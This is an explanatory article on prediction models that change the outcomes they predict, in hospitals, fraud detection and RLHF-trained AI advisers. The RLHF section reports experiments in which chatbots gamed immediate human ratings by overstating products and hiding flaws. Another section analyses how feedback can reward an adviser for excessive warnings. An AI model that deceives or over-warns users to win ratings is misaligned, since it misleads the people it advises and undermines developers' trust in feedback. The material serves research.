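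In one common situation, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. This happens when a treatment never reduces anyone's chance of survival and doctors reserve it for patients with a good prognosis. It holds whether the treatment is newly available and the policy helps, or doctors used to give it to everyone and the policy does harm. It also holds however accurate the model was before deployment, so a strong validation result doesn't rule out harm. When doctors treat high-risk patients, the AUC is certain to rise only if the treatment harms both high-risk and low-risk patients. Few treatments in use do that, because regulators usually require evidence of an average benefit, but the AUC can still rise if a treatment harms some patients.

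To find out whether harm could go unnoticed with ordinary treatments, van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated the results for more than 4,600 combinations of settings. They varied the size of the groups, the difference in risk between them, and the effect of treatment, which could be better in one group than in the other. At its strongest, treatment multiplied or divided one group's odds of the outcome by 2.5. Every combination agreed with the table. Even when treatment helped on average, some policies harmed patients while raising the AUC, sometimes by more than 0.1. This also happened when treatment worked about equally well in both groups. Moderate effects are therefore enough for harm to go unnoticed, but the calculation cannot show how often hospitals adopt such policies, because the researchers chose the settings.

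Few hospitals could rely on the table, because doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, most models use many features, and the AUC also depends on which patients are tested. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 104 heart-disease models whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of the fall occurred because the new patients were more alike and therefore harder to rank. A hospital that read the table literally would take such a change as a sign of benefit or harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using the table only to judge, after a hospital has deployed a model without a proper evaluation, whether the model did harm.

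### A model that stays calibrated

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model can remain calibrated after deployment only if it has changed nothing that matters to the outcome. Their proof uses the same setting, with two groups that receive different predictions. If the model is calibrated on the old data, its prediction for each group equals that group's event rate under the old policy. If it is still calibrated after deployment, the same prediction also equals the event rate under the new policy, so the two rates must be equal. For each group, then, either treatment did not change or the change had no effect. At the cancer centre, the prediction of 50% for fast-growing tumours could have stayed correct only if radiotherapy had no effect on them.

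Even here, such a model can be useful for choosing treatment, because treatment affects more than the outcome the model predicts. Suppose the centre had used the model to stop radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours. Survival would have stayed at 70% and 50% and the model would have remained calibrated, but 500 people would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them.

When a model uses more features, different kinds of patients can receive the same prediction, and calibration constrains only their average risk. Suppose 1,000 patients have a predicted risk of 40%, and treatment based on that prediction lowers the risk to 30% for half of them and raises it to 50% for the other half. There are 400 events with or without the treatment, so the model stays calibrated even though the treatment helped some patients and harmed others. But if a model is calibrated both before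 and after deployment and gives the same mix of scores, the total number of events must also stay the same, whatever the earlier treatment policy was.

Even this weaker result fails if the patients change in ways that the model doesn't measure. Patients with a score of 40% might now have a true untreated risk of 50%, and treatment might bring it back to 40%. The model would then look perfectly calibrated even though treatment had prevented a fifth of their events. A calibration check on a few hundred patients would also miss a small benefit or harm.

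The theorem doesn't conflict with the earlier example in which repeated retraining settled on a forecast of 37.5%. That forecast was calibrated only after staff began acting on it. Before the warnings began, 60% of patients had the event, so the model had greatly changed outcomes.

Calibration before deployment is even less informative about whether treatment helps. *2-Step Agent* (2026) describes two imaginary populations in which the same model is perfectly calibrated. Treatment raises the outcome in one, where past patients received a lot of it, and lowers the outcome in the other, where they received little. Average outcomes are the same in both, so a decision-maker who is wrong about how much treatment past patients received can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct prediction. In the example, telling the decision-maker the correct amount was enough to fix the mistake.

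### Self-fulfilling prognoses in intensive care

Patients in intensive care are especially exposed to this kind of error, because doctors there often limit treatment when they expect a patient to die. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a form of life support. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients go without it and die. When the hospital retrains the model on the later data, the prediction falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved enough in the meantime to save some of these patients, but the hospital can't tell because it hasn't tried ECMO on any of them recently.

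The available evidence from real patients is about doctors' own judgements. A do-not-resuscitate order, which doctors may write early in a severe illness, tells staff not to attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart or breathing stops. It isn't meant to limit other care. The Swedish study *Early do-not-resuscitate orders in intracerebral haemorrhage* followed patients with bleeding in the brain, 41% of whom had such an order early on. Within a month, 61% of the patients with an order had died, compared with 14% of those without. After the researchers adjusted for known predictors of death, the risk was still 3.5 times as high with an order.

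The orders may have led staff to treat these patients less actively in general, so that the poor prognosis helped cause the deaths. Doctors may also have written orders for the sickest patients, having noticed signs of danger that were not in the researchers' data. The study cannot separate these two explanations, and probably both contributed. The study is also only indirect evidence about intensive care, which just 9% of the patients received.

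Evidence from Salford Royal Hospital in England suggests that these decisions depend partly on how a hospital organises its care. *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose* compares patients with brain haemorrhage before and after the hospital introduced a new package of care. The share with a do-not-resuscitate order in the first 24 hours fell from 27.5% to 16.1%, and the share admitted to critical care within 72 hours rose from 18.4% to 29.8%. Differences between the patients may explain part of the change, and the figures don't show that anyone survived because of it. But a model trained on such records would probably learn the hospital's practices as well as the course of the disease. If it predicted death for patients whom doctors had given less care, its predictions could be accurate for as long as those practices lasted.

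### Monitoring a model in use

Policy on medical AI still relies heavily on the measures that can fail in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues examined guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency, and found that both recommend monitoring after deployment, but mainly of predictive performance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

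In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) urge policymakers to treat continuous performance monitoring as a core part of responsible deployment. Their brief deals mainly with radiology, which accounts for about 76% of the AI devices the FDA has authorised. The advice is safer there than for sepsis alerts, because a tumour visible on a scan stays on that scan whatever the doctor does next. Monitoring is harder when a model forecasts an event that doctors can still prevent.

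Ansari and colleagues consider three ways to monitor such a model and find problems with all of them.

- **Withholding the model's output from randomly chosen patients.** This gives an accurate measure of performance, but it amounts to a trial that never ends. Once doctors have built a tool into their routine, patients without it may be at risk or receive less than their fair share of care.
- **Tracking patients' outcomes instead of the model's accuracy.** An accurate model may bring no improvement because doctors distrust it or have no effective treatment to offer. Outcomes may also improve because of the season or a change in practice elsewhere in the hospital.
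- **Adding treatment to the model as another predictor.** This works only if treated and untreated patients are comparable once the model's other predictors are taken into account, which is rarely true. In ordinary records the treated patients tend to be the sicker ones, so a model may learn to read treatment as a sign of danger. It would then raise the predicted risk of the very patients whom treatment had protected, and seem to exaggerate even more.

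Their objection to tracking outcomes holds if the aim is to find out whether the model still predicts risk correctly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues instead want to find out whether using the model helps patients, so they want hospitals to monitor outcomes and changes in treatment. They accept that the same outside influences can affect a comparison of results before and after deployment. They think the best evidence comes from a *cluster-randomised trial*, which gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then compares outcomes for the two groups' patients.

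Balcarcel and colleagues also favour such trials but consider them impractical for models that change continually. A trial is expensive, sometimes unethical, and can take years, by which time the hospital may have altered the model or the patients may be different. They suggest that hospitals also record how often staff follow a model's recommendations. If staff usually follow them and the model seems to exaggerate risk, the treatment may be working. If staff mostly ignore them, successful treatment is a less likely explanation, and the model may in fact be exaggerating the risk. Such a record is cheap to keep, but it can't distinguish a treatment that works from a useless one that staff usually give in response to exaggerated warnings.

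According to Ansari and colleagues, one common measure, the share of patients without an alert who stay well, remains reliable if the model influences care only through its alerts. Those patients then receive the care they would have received anyway, so the share still shows how far staff can trust the absence of an alert. On the ward, it is 90% both before and after staff begin to act on the warnings. For patients with an alert, Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many events treatment prevented and adding them back, which requires data on everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

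## What does a model learn from outcomes that its own warnings changed?

Hospitals replace their risk models as patients, treatments and statistical methods change. A new model needs recent data, but recent patients' doctors could already act on the old model's risk scores. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) examines the effects of training a new model on such data and replacing the old one with it, a practice the paper calls *naive updating*.

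Analysts train the first score, ρ₀, on patients whose doctors had no score, so it estimates the risk when no score prompts doctors to act. They train its replacement, ρ₁, on patients whose doctors had seen ρ₀, so it estimates the risk after doctors have responded to ρ₀. Both estimates can be perfectly correct. But once the hospital replaces ρ₀ with ρ₁, doctors no longer see ρ₀ or respond to it, so ρ₁ estimates the risk under conditions that no longer hold.

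Liley and colleagues compare this to flu vaccination, which can make the risk of flu look so low that the vaccine no longer seems necessary.

Their medical example is a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. Each January, analysts compute it from patients' records and send it to doctors. Suppose the first score correctly shows that a drug, D, raises the risk of admission. Doctors take patients off D, and admissions fall. In December, the analysts train a new score by pairing each patient's January prescriptions with what happened during the year. Many of the patients listed as taking D had stopped by February, so the new score underestimates D's danger.

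The error can be large. Suppose 1,000 patients take D in January, and their risk of emergency admission is 30% if they stay on it and 10% if they stop. Doctors take 800 of them off it. The 200 who stay on D have 60 admissions and the other 800 have 80, for a total of 140. The new score then gives patients on D a risk of 14%. Similar patients who never took D have a risk of 10%, so the drug seems to add four percentage points when it really adds 20. If doctors conclude that D is nearly harmless and leave the next 1,000 patients on it, 300 of them will need emergency admission.

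If the analysts also had the February prescriptions, they could compare patients who were taking D with those who were not. Liley and colleagues recommend collecting such data where possible. The comparison is still misleading if doctors also changed something the records omit, such as how closely they watched these patients.

Another option is to keep the old score and use the new one alongside it. Doctors respond to ρ₀ first, and ρ₁ then gives the correct remaining risk. Liley and colleagues studied this in a simplified setting where analysts add another score every year. If risks and treatment change gradually enough, all patients move towards the same level of risk, at which doctors would leave treatment unchanged. Reaching that level may cost far more than a hospital can afford, and if doctors respond in some plausible ways, the scores vary chaotically from year to year.

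### When successive scores settle down

For patients of a given kind, let h(ρ) be the event rate that follows when doctors see the score ρ. If each new score matches the latest data perfectly, then

ρ(next) = h(ρ)

The earlier hospital example, in which retraining settled on a forecast of 0.375, follows this rule with h(ρ) = 0.6 − 0.6ρ. Liley and colleagues let h be a curve that differs between kinds of patient. They assume that a higher score always leads to more intervention and that more intervention always lowers the risk. Each curve therefore slopes downwards and has exactly one fixed point, a score that retraining leaves unchanged. A score above the fixed point leads to a new score below it, and a score below leads to a new score above.

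Whether the scores converge depends on how steep the curve is. Its steepness is how much doctors change a patient's treatment when the score changes, multiplied by how much the risk changes in response. The scores converge if this product stays below 1 over a range that the scores do not leave. If the slope at the fixed point is −1 or steeper, the scores end up alternating between two values, unless the first score equals the fixed point.

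Liley and colleagues give formulas for a patient whose risk without action is 50%. In a mild version, successive scores are 50%, 40%, 41.7% and 41.4%, and then stay at about 41.4%. In the other version, doctors respond to the score in the same way, but each change in treatment shifts the log-odds of the event eight times as far. The scores are then 50%, 3.8%, 42.7% and 5.5%, and eventually alternate between about 33% and 9%, both far from the 50% risk without action.

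A cut-off can produce wider swings. Suppose a hospital treats every patient with a score above 0.3, and treatment lowers the risk from 0.6 to 0.1.

| Year | Score in use | Does the hospital treat? | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | No | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.1 |

Every score fits the previous year's data perfectly and is wrong by 50 points in the year doctors use it. A hospital that kept its first score would have 100 events per 1,000 patients every year. One that retrained annually would alternate between 100 and 600. The theorem doesn't cover this jump at 0.3, because it applies only when treatment and risk change smoothly.

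Training on all past years instead of only the latest would reduce the swings in the score but would not solve the problem. Liley and colleagues leave the general effect of pooling data as an open question, but in this example the pooled score stays near 0.3, sometimes just above the cut-off and sometimes just below. The hospital therefore treats patients in about three years out of five and averages 300 events per 1,000 patients.

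Even scores that settle may not give a hospital the best outcomes for its money. Liley and colleagues construct a case with two equally common kinds of patient, whose stable scores are about 63% and 23%. With those scores, there are 428 events per 1,000 patients. Announcing 100% for the first kind and 0% for the second would cost the same but lead to slightly fewer events, 423, because staff would concentrate their efforts on the patients at higher risk.

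### How a better method can produce a worse score

Analysts may also replace a score because they have a better statistical method. Liley and colleagues simulated a case in which this backfires. The first method crudely divides patients into two groups and gives everyone in a group the same risk. In the data they used, those risks were 73.3% and 20.0%. The second method, logistic regression, fits a smooth curve and has exactly the right form for patients whose scores nobody has acted on.

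If nobody acts on the scores, the crude method is off by 12.4 percentage points on average and the regression by 5.6. But if staff act on the crude score and analysts fit the regression to the resulting data, the regression is off by 19.7 points.

This happens because the crude score produced a pattern in the data that the regression can't fit. In this simulation, staff move care from patients with low scores to patients with high ones. Two patients just either side of the cutoff between the groups both start with a risk of about 50%. After staff respond, the risk is about 20% for the patient just above the cutoff and about 86% for the patient just below it. A logistic curve changes gradually and in one direction, so it can't reproduce this sudden drop.

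Managers who compared the 12.4 with the 19.7 would wrongly conclude that the regression was the worse method and might refuse to adopt it. Liley and colleagues advise fitting both methods to data from the same period, which helps to separate a fault in the method from the effect of the interventions. They add that without a group of patients who are not scored, managers may not notice that performance is getting worse.

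### When the outcomes disappear

In these examples, the hospital still records every patient's outcome. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, point out that a lender can change outcomes too, because charging a risky applicant more interest may cause the predicted default. But a refused loan or a blocked card payment leaves no outcome to learn from.

Card fraud shows how few usable outcomes may remain. *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026) follows 10,000 fraudulent payments through a card network that handles a million payments a month. Dhama works at Mastercard, but the figures are illustrative and do not describe Mastercard's data.

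| What happens | Frauds lost to training | Frauds remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals attempt the payments | – | 10,000 |
| The network declines some of them | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Nobody reports some of the rest | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Some reports arrive too late for training | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Some reports have the wrong label | About 200 | About 2,300 |

The true fraud rate is 1%, but a model trained on the remaining data would estimate it at about 0.24%. Only the first loss comes from acting on warnings. If the network had approved all 10,000 payments, and people had reported the extra 4,000 as reliably and promptly as the others, the model would have received about 3,800 correctly labeled frauds. So most of the shortfall would exist even if nobody used the model to block payments.

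Besides the gap left by declined payments, the data can contain false labels from unreported frauds. If analysts treat every approved payment without a fraud report as honest, the 2,000 unreported frauds and the 1,500 late ones are labelled honest in the training data, and the new model learns to approve payments like them. The correctly labelled frauds are also unusual, because they tend to be easy to recognise and to come from banks that report fraud carefully and quickly.

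Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove the error. Dhama shows that when analysts use only payments with known outcomes, the error in their estimated fraud rate equals the covariance between a payment's risk of fraud and its chance of having a known outcome, divided by the average of that chance. Suppose 90% of payments are ordinary, with a fraud rate of 0.5%, and 10% are suspicious, with a rate of 5.5%, so the overall rate is 1%. If analysts learn the outcome of 80% of the ordinary payments but only 20% of the suspicious ones, they will calculate a rate of about 0.64%, however many payments they examine.

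The three causes of missing outcomes can push this error in different directions. Declining the riskiest payments makes fraud look rarer. If banks report expensive frauds more often, or process clear-cut cases faster, fraud can look more common among the payments with known outcomes.

A model could still be right about each kind of payment when its overall fraud rate is wrong. In the example with two kinds, 5.5% of the suspicious payments with known outcomes are fraudulent, the same share as among all suspicious payments. This works only if the decision to decline a payment depends on information the model also has. Dhama describes a bank that declines payments because of its own account alerts, which the card network can't see. The payments the bank approves are safer than the declined ones that look identical to the network, so a model trained on the approved payments underestimates the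 risk of fraud.

If the network declines every payment of a certain kind, the next model has no outcomes for that kind and has to extrapolate from others. If it rated these payments as safe, the network would start approving the frauds that the old model stopped. Criminals can also take advantage of slow reporting. Dhama points out that they can do this without access to the model, as long as they know where reports take longest to arrive, for example in cross-border payments with long disputes.

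### Which patterns survive repeated retraining

Repeated retraining can still recover something true, even when a model strongly influences its own data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves this for outcomes that are partly independent of the model. He assumes that

average outcome = α × stable signal + β × current prediction

The *stable signal* is a property of the case that the model does not affect. If a website predicts how long people will watch a video, the stable signal might be the video's quality. The site displays videos with long predicted watch times more prominently, which makes people watch them for longer. The number β measures how much the prediction affects watch time, and α measures how much quality affects it.

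Suppose α is 1, and two videos would hold viewers for 10 and 5 minutes on quality alone. If β is 0.5, repeated retraining leads to predictions of 20 and 10 minutes. The site ranks the videos correctly, but both predictions are double what quality alone would produce. If β is 1 or more, the predictions generally grow without limit.

Analysts can prevent this growth with *regularisation*, a penalty of size δ (delta) on large predictions. Retraining then converges whenever β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With β at 3 and δ at 6, the predictions settle at 2.5 and 1.25 minutes. The prediction for the better video is still twice the other, although neither is a sensible forecast.

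A site that needs only a ranking can instead rescale all its predictions to the same overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the ranking however strong the positive feedback is, unless the first model has the ranking exactly backwards. Strong feedback slows the process. If a click depends 90% on where the site displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, each round is guaranteed to remove only a tenth of the error, by Hardt's measure, so halving the error could take about seven rounds.

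Hardt concludes that retraining preserves rankings but not absolute numbers. That is useful for a video site, but a doctor has to weigh the size of a risk against the harms of treatment. The ranking can also change if feedback is stronger for some cases than for others, as Hardt's formulas for that situation imply. For example, two groups of patients might have untreated risks of 60% and 50%, with staff treating a share of each group equal to its predicted risk. If the treatment always works in the first group and never in the second, retraining settles on predictions of 37.5% and 50%, which makes the group with the higher untreated risk look safer.

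Hardt also shows how to calculate the strength of the feedback, β, from three successive models. In the earlier hospital example, three successive forecasts were 0.24, 0.456 and 0.326. The first change is +0.216 and the second is about −0.130, which is −0.6 times the first, so β is −0.6. Subtracting the first forecast's influence from the second forecast gives 0.456 + 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.6, which is the true risk without action.

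This works because the forecasts were still changing, so the hospital had in effect tried several levels of treatment. Once the forecasts settle at 0.375, there are no changes to compare. The calculation also requires the response to be linear and to stay the same from round to round. If the treatment improved or the patients became sicker between rounds, the calculation would give the wrong answer.

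The same reasoning applies to language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote. If a tenth of each new training set is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by a tenth each round. If developers instead keep all the old text and add new material in the same proportions, the gap shrinks far more slowly. After many rounds, halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. Both results assume unlimited data and perfect training.

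### Feedback loops in regulation

In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting developers update medical models after approval as long as they monitored performance. Liley and colleagues called this approach potentially seriously flawed because it could permit naive updating.

The EU's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and must take appropriate measures against any such loops.

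This duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the new dates. The rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

It is unclear how well the duty fits the problem Liley and colleagues describe. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness. The duty concerns "possibly biased outputs", but the first score in the drug example was accurate, and the later data misled the analysts because doctors had responded sensibly to that score. A developer who replaces one fixed score with another each January might also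 argue that neither score continues to learn.

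## How does the problem affect the training and oversight of AI advisers?

The risk scores described so far are trained on recorded outcomes. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT is trained partly on people's opinions of its answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the assistant to give answers that this model scores highly. People usually choose as soon as they have read the answers. If the question is whether to repair or replace an old boiler, they choose before anyone knows how well the boiler will work afterwards.

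A rating given before the outcome is known depends on what the person expects to happen, and the assistant's answer has shaped those expectations. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on such ratings rewards an assistant for making people too optimistic. Asking people later would help, but they can report only on the option they took. For example, a homeowner who replaces a boiler never finds out whether a repair would have lasted.

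### An experiment with shopping advice

Liang and colleagues tested their argument in a simulated online shop. A customer wants, for example, the cheapest television with 8K resolution and asks a chatbot about three models. The chatbot has a table of each model's price and eight features, with some features left unspecified. The customer can't see the features and can learn about them only from the chatbot.

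A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. In each round it consulted the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and chose the shop with the better service. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 such comparisons for training and used them to train two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as chatbots. They varied what the customer knew when comparing the shops:

- With **immediate feedback**, the customer knew only what the chatbots had said.
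- With **partial hindsight**, the customer also received limited information about the outcome, such as whether the chosen product met the requirement. Liang and colleagues consider this closer to real life.
- With **oracle hindsight**, the customer received the full set of outcome information.

The *true utility* score measures how much customers really benefited. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. For a suitable product, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scores 1. These are the results for Llama-2-7B with one common training method, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

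| Feedback used in training | Average rating | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

A chatbot trained on immediate feedback earned nearly perfect ratings but left its customers worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing. Their average true utility was −0.71, and since no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of them bought a product that failed their requirement. In one conversation, the chatbot recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the table did not give its resolution. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight correctly recommended a $1,438 television. Immediate feedback also raised ratings and lowered true utility when the chatbots advised on restaurants and online courses.

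Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to try versions of Llama-3-8B trained in the two ways. Each person did one shopping task with prewritten chatbot replies and rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
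|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The early ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the better one. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a person's early rating and how well the person did.

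The harm also extended slightly beyond shopping. On a test of whether models can recognise made-up answers to questions, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback about shopping, but was 58% after training with partial hindsight. Both chatbots were small models from 2023 and 2024, so these effects may be larger or smaller in today's assistants.

Partial hindsight still leaves errors that customers cannot discover. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, found that it had adjustable racks and had no reason to complain. Participants in the human study who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so they would have had no reason to lower their rating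 of a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase.

Oracle hindsight would expose both mistakes. It is possible in a simulated shop because the table describes every product. Outside a simulation, it would require the counterfactual outcome, which nobody observes.

### What simulated outcomes can correct

Collecting ratings after real outcomes would be slow, and bad advice would harm some people in the meantime. Liang and colleagues therefore use a language model to simulate what happens after the customer decides. They accept that the simulator will make mistakes, but argue that these won't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, provided developers keep the conversation out of the simulator's input. False promises can't improve the simulated outcome of a given purchase, even though they can raise an immediate rating.

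This removes one reason for a chatbot to mislead people, but it doesn't provide ground truth. If the simulator is consistently wrong about something, the adviser will learn to give advice that fits the error. Suppose a danger has a 40% chance of occurring, a precaution always prevents it, and the precaution costs a fifth as much as the harm. People should take the precaution. But a simulator trained on records of people who mostly took it might estimate the chance of the danger at only 10%. In its simulations, people who skip the precaution do better on average, so evaluators will prefer an adviser that doesn't recommend it. Running more simulations wouldn't fix this, because they would all use the wrong risk.

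The shopping experiment could not reveal this weakness, because a television's resolution is the same whoever buys it. The simulator only had to check whether a product met a requirement. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70B simulator with the smaller Llama-2-7B, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, so the method still works with a weaker simulator when the outcome is a fixed fact. Predicting how a treated patient would have fared without treatment is much harder, and that patient's records can't show whether the prediction was right.

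Liang and colleagues also prove that longer follow-up brings ratings closer to what they would be if evaluators could see all the consequences. Let each step into the future count γ (gamma) times as much as the one before, and let R be the most that the benefit can vary in a single step. Stopping after N steps then changes the difference in benefit between two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

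If γ is 0.9 and R is 1, this limit is 9 with no follow-up and about 0.05 after 50 steps. The proof assumes that the evaluator sees the outcomes of both pieces of advice. A simulator can produce both for the same person, but when a real patient has to choose between surgery and waiting, the evaluator sees only the outcome of that choice, however long the follow-up.

### Why feedback can reward too many warnings

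Suppose an AI adviser warns its users in 100 cases, and the danger is real in 20 of them. Users heed 90 of the warnings. Assume they are equally likely to heed true and false warnings, and the precaution always works.

| | Danger was real | False alarm | What people see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users heed the warning | 18 | 72 | 90 cases without harm |
| Users ignore the warning | 2 | 8 | 2 cases of harm, 8 false alarms |

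The 72 false alarms that users heeded look the same as the 18 heeded warnings that prevented harm. If raters count all 90 as successes, along with the two ignored warnings that came true, the adviser seems to have been right 92 times instead of 20. But if the adviser fails to warn of a real danger, the harm occurs and everyone can see the mistake.

Suppose that in training, an adviser loses one point for each visible mistake, whether a false alarm or a missed danger. If the chance of danger is p, the adviser loses p points on average by staying silent. A false alarm is visible only if the user ignores the warning, so if users ignore 10% of warnings, the adviser loses 0.1 × (1 − p) points on average by warning. It therefore does better by warning whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. The cut-off would be 50% if every false alarm were visible, and about 1% if users heeded 99% of warnings,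 so an adviser that people trust more has more to gain from excessive warnings.

The ignored warnings are a partial check. Two of the ten came true, which matches the real rate of 20%, but a sample this small is consistent with any rate from about 3% to 56%. People also tend to ignore the warnings they find least believable, and those may be false more often than the rest.

*When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) describes a similar imbalance in what hospitals notice, using invented figures for radiologists who read scans with AI. Among 1,000 patients, the AI leads radiologists to find 25 cancers they would have missed and to miss 10 they would have found. A missed cancer usually prompts a review, while a correct diagnosis hardly ever does, so Lehner and Yeo assume that hospitals discover the AI's role in 80% of these misses and 1% of these finds. A hospital would then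 know of eight of the 10 cancers missed because of the AI and, on average, 0.25 of the 25 found because of it.

A real example is Cruise, which ran self-driving taxis in San Francisco. A 2023 report found that these taxis caused 94% fewer accidents than human drivers offering a similar service, but nobody could identify the people who had been spared. About a week after the report, a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian for about 20 feet after another car had knocked the person into its path. California withdrew the company's licence, and its owner, General Motors, took the taxis off the road everywhere.

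Lehner and Yeo worry that this imbalance will lead organisations to abandon useful systems. A developer could also make a system warn more often, since false alarms attract less attention. In the radiology example, hospitals discover only 10% of the false alarms that the AI causes.

### When costs and complaints correct the excess

A high rate of false alarms isn't necessarily a fault. In the example with 100 warnings, users took 90 precautions and prevented 18 harms, which was worthwhile if each precaution cost less than a fifth as much as each harm. Training would favour the right number of warnings if the adviser lost points in proportion to the cost of every precaution and every harm. The adviser would then score best by warning only when the chance of harm exceeded the cost of the precaution divided by the cost of the harm.

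This works only if the people who give the feedback bear the downsides of following the advice. A driver who makes a long detour to avoid a flood will notice the lost time, but a patient whose insurer pays for an unnecessary scan may not mind. People who believe that a warning saved them may also forgive great expense or inconvenience, even if there was no danger.

When people tire of false alarms, they start to ignore warnings and so discover that more of them were false. Their complaints can then also correct the excess. If users heeded only half of the 100 warnings, they would discover 40 false alarms instead of 8, and the adviser's cut-off would rise from 9% to 33%. But 10 of the 20 real dangers would then cause harm, instead of 2.

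Liang and colleagues found that chatbots trained on immediate ratings exaggerated a product's good features and left out or played down the bad ones. Such ratings could also discourage warnings, since people may rate an adviser lower for an unwelcome one. Training is therefore likely to produce too few warnings if people rate advice immediately, and too many if developers mainly react to reports of harm. Scoring rules designed for advice are meant to remove these incentives.

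### How advice can weaken the human check on it

People can protect themselves from bad advice by checking it. A doctor who sees an AI's risk score can still order a test or read the patient's records. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model mathematically how advice changes the amount of checking. In the model, the decision-maker knows how reliable the advice is and updates her beliefs correctly. She then decides how much more information to buy by weighing its cost against the expected improvement in her decision. Chen and colleagues measure the quality of her decision without subtracting the cost of checking, since that cost often falls on the decision-maker alone.

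In the paper's main example, a doctor must decide whether to treat patients of three kinds. Treatment gives a benefit of 1 to patients with a mild condition and 3 to those with a severe one, but does harm of 3 to the rest. The AI identifies every severe case without error but can't tell the other two groups apart. The figures below, for 1,000 patients, follow from the example.

| | Patients | Treated without AI advice | Treated with AI advice |
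|---|---|---|---|
| Mild condition (benefit 1) | 300 | 133 | 0 |
| Treatment harmful (harm 3) | 600 | 9 | 0 |
| Severe condition (benefit 3) | 100 | 86 | 100 |
| Total benefit | | 364 | 300 |

Without the AI, the doctor investigates before deciding. She finds most of the severe cases and nearly half of the mild ones, and makes a few harmful mistakes. With the AI, she treats the severe cases and stops investigating the rest. Treatment is twice as likely to harm each remaining patient as to help them, and finding the mild cases is no longer worth the effort. The total benefit to patients falls by 17.6%, although the AI makes no mistakes. The doctor is still better off by her own reckoning, because the effort she saves outweighs the benefit her patients lose.

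Measuring the AI's accuracy would not reveal this loss, because the AI correctly classified every patient as severe or not severe. Less checking also reduces feedback, since the tests the doctor no longer orders would have shown which of her untreated patients had the mild condition. If the AI were less reliable, those tests could also have exposed its errors.

Chen and colleagues also prove that such a loss is impossible when only two states of the world matter, such as whether a danger is present or absent. This holds for any set of actions and benefits, and for a broad class of checking costs. With three or more states, better advice can make decisions worse before it improves them, because advice may become persuasive enough to stop people checking before it is accurate enough to replace the checks. Making advice easier to interpret can also make decisions worse.

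These results are theoretical. They show that such losses can occur, but not how common they are. The 17.6% figure depends on the chosen benefits and costs, and in another of the paper's examples the loss is about 0.6%. The model also assumes that users trust an adviser exactly as much as they should, but real users may trust it more or less than that. Chen and colleagues recommend that audits record follow-up tests, searches and reviews of records as well as final decisions. Trials that give advice to some people and not to others, such as one of an AI adviser in Kenya, can measure whether decisions improve overall.

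### Danger ratings and tests without safeguards

AI companies also issue warnings about their own models. OpenAI gives a model its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The company adds safeguards to models with a high rating, such as refusing certain requests and restricting who can use the model.

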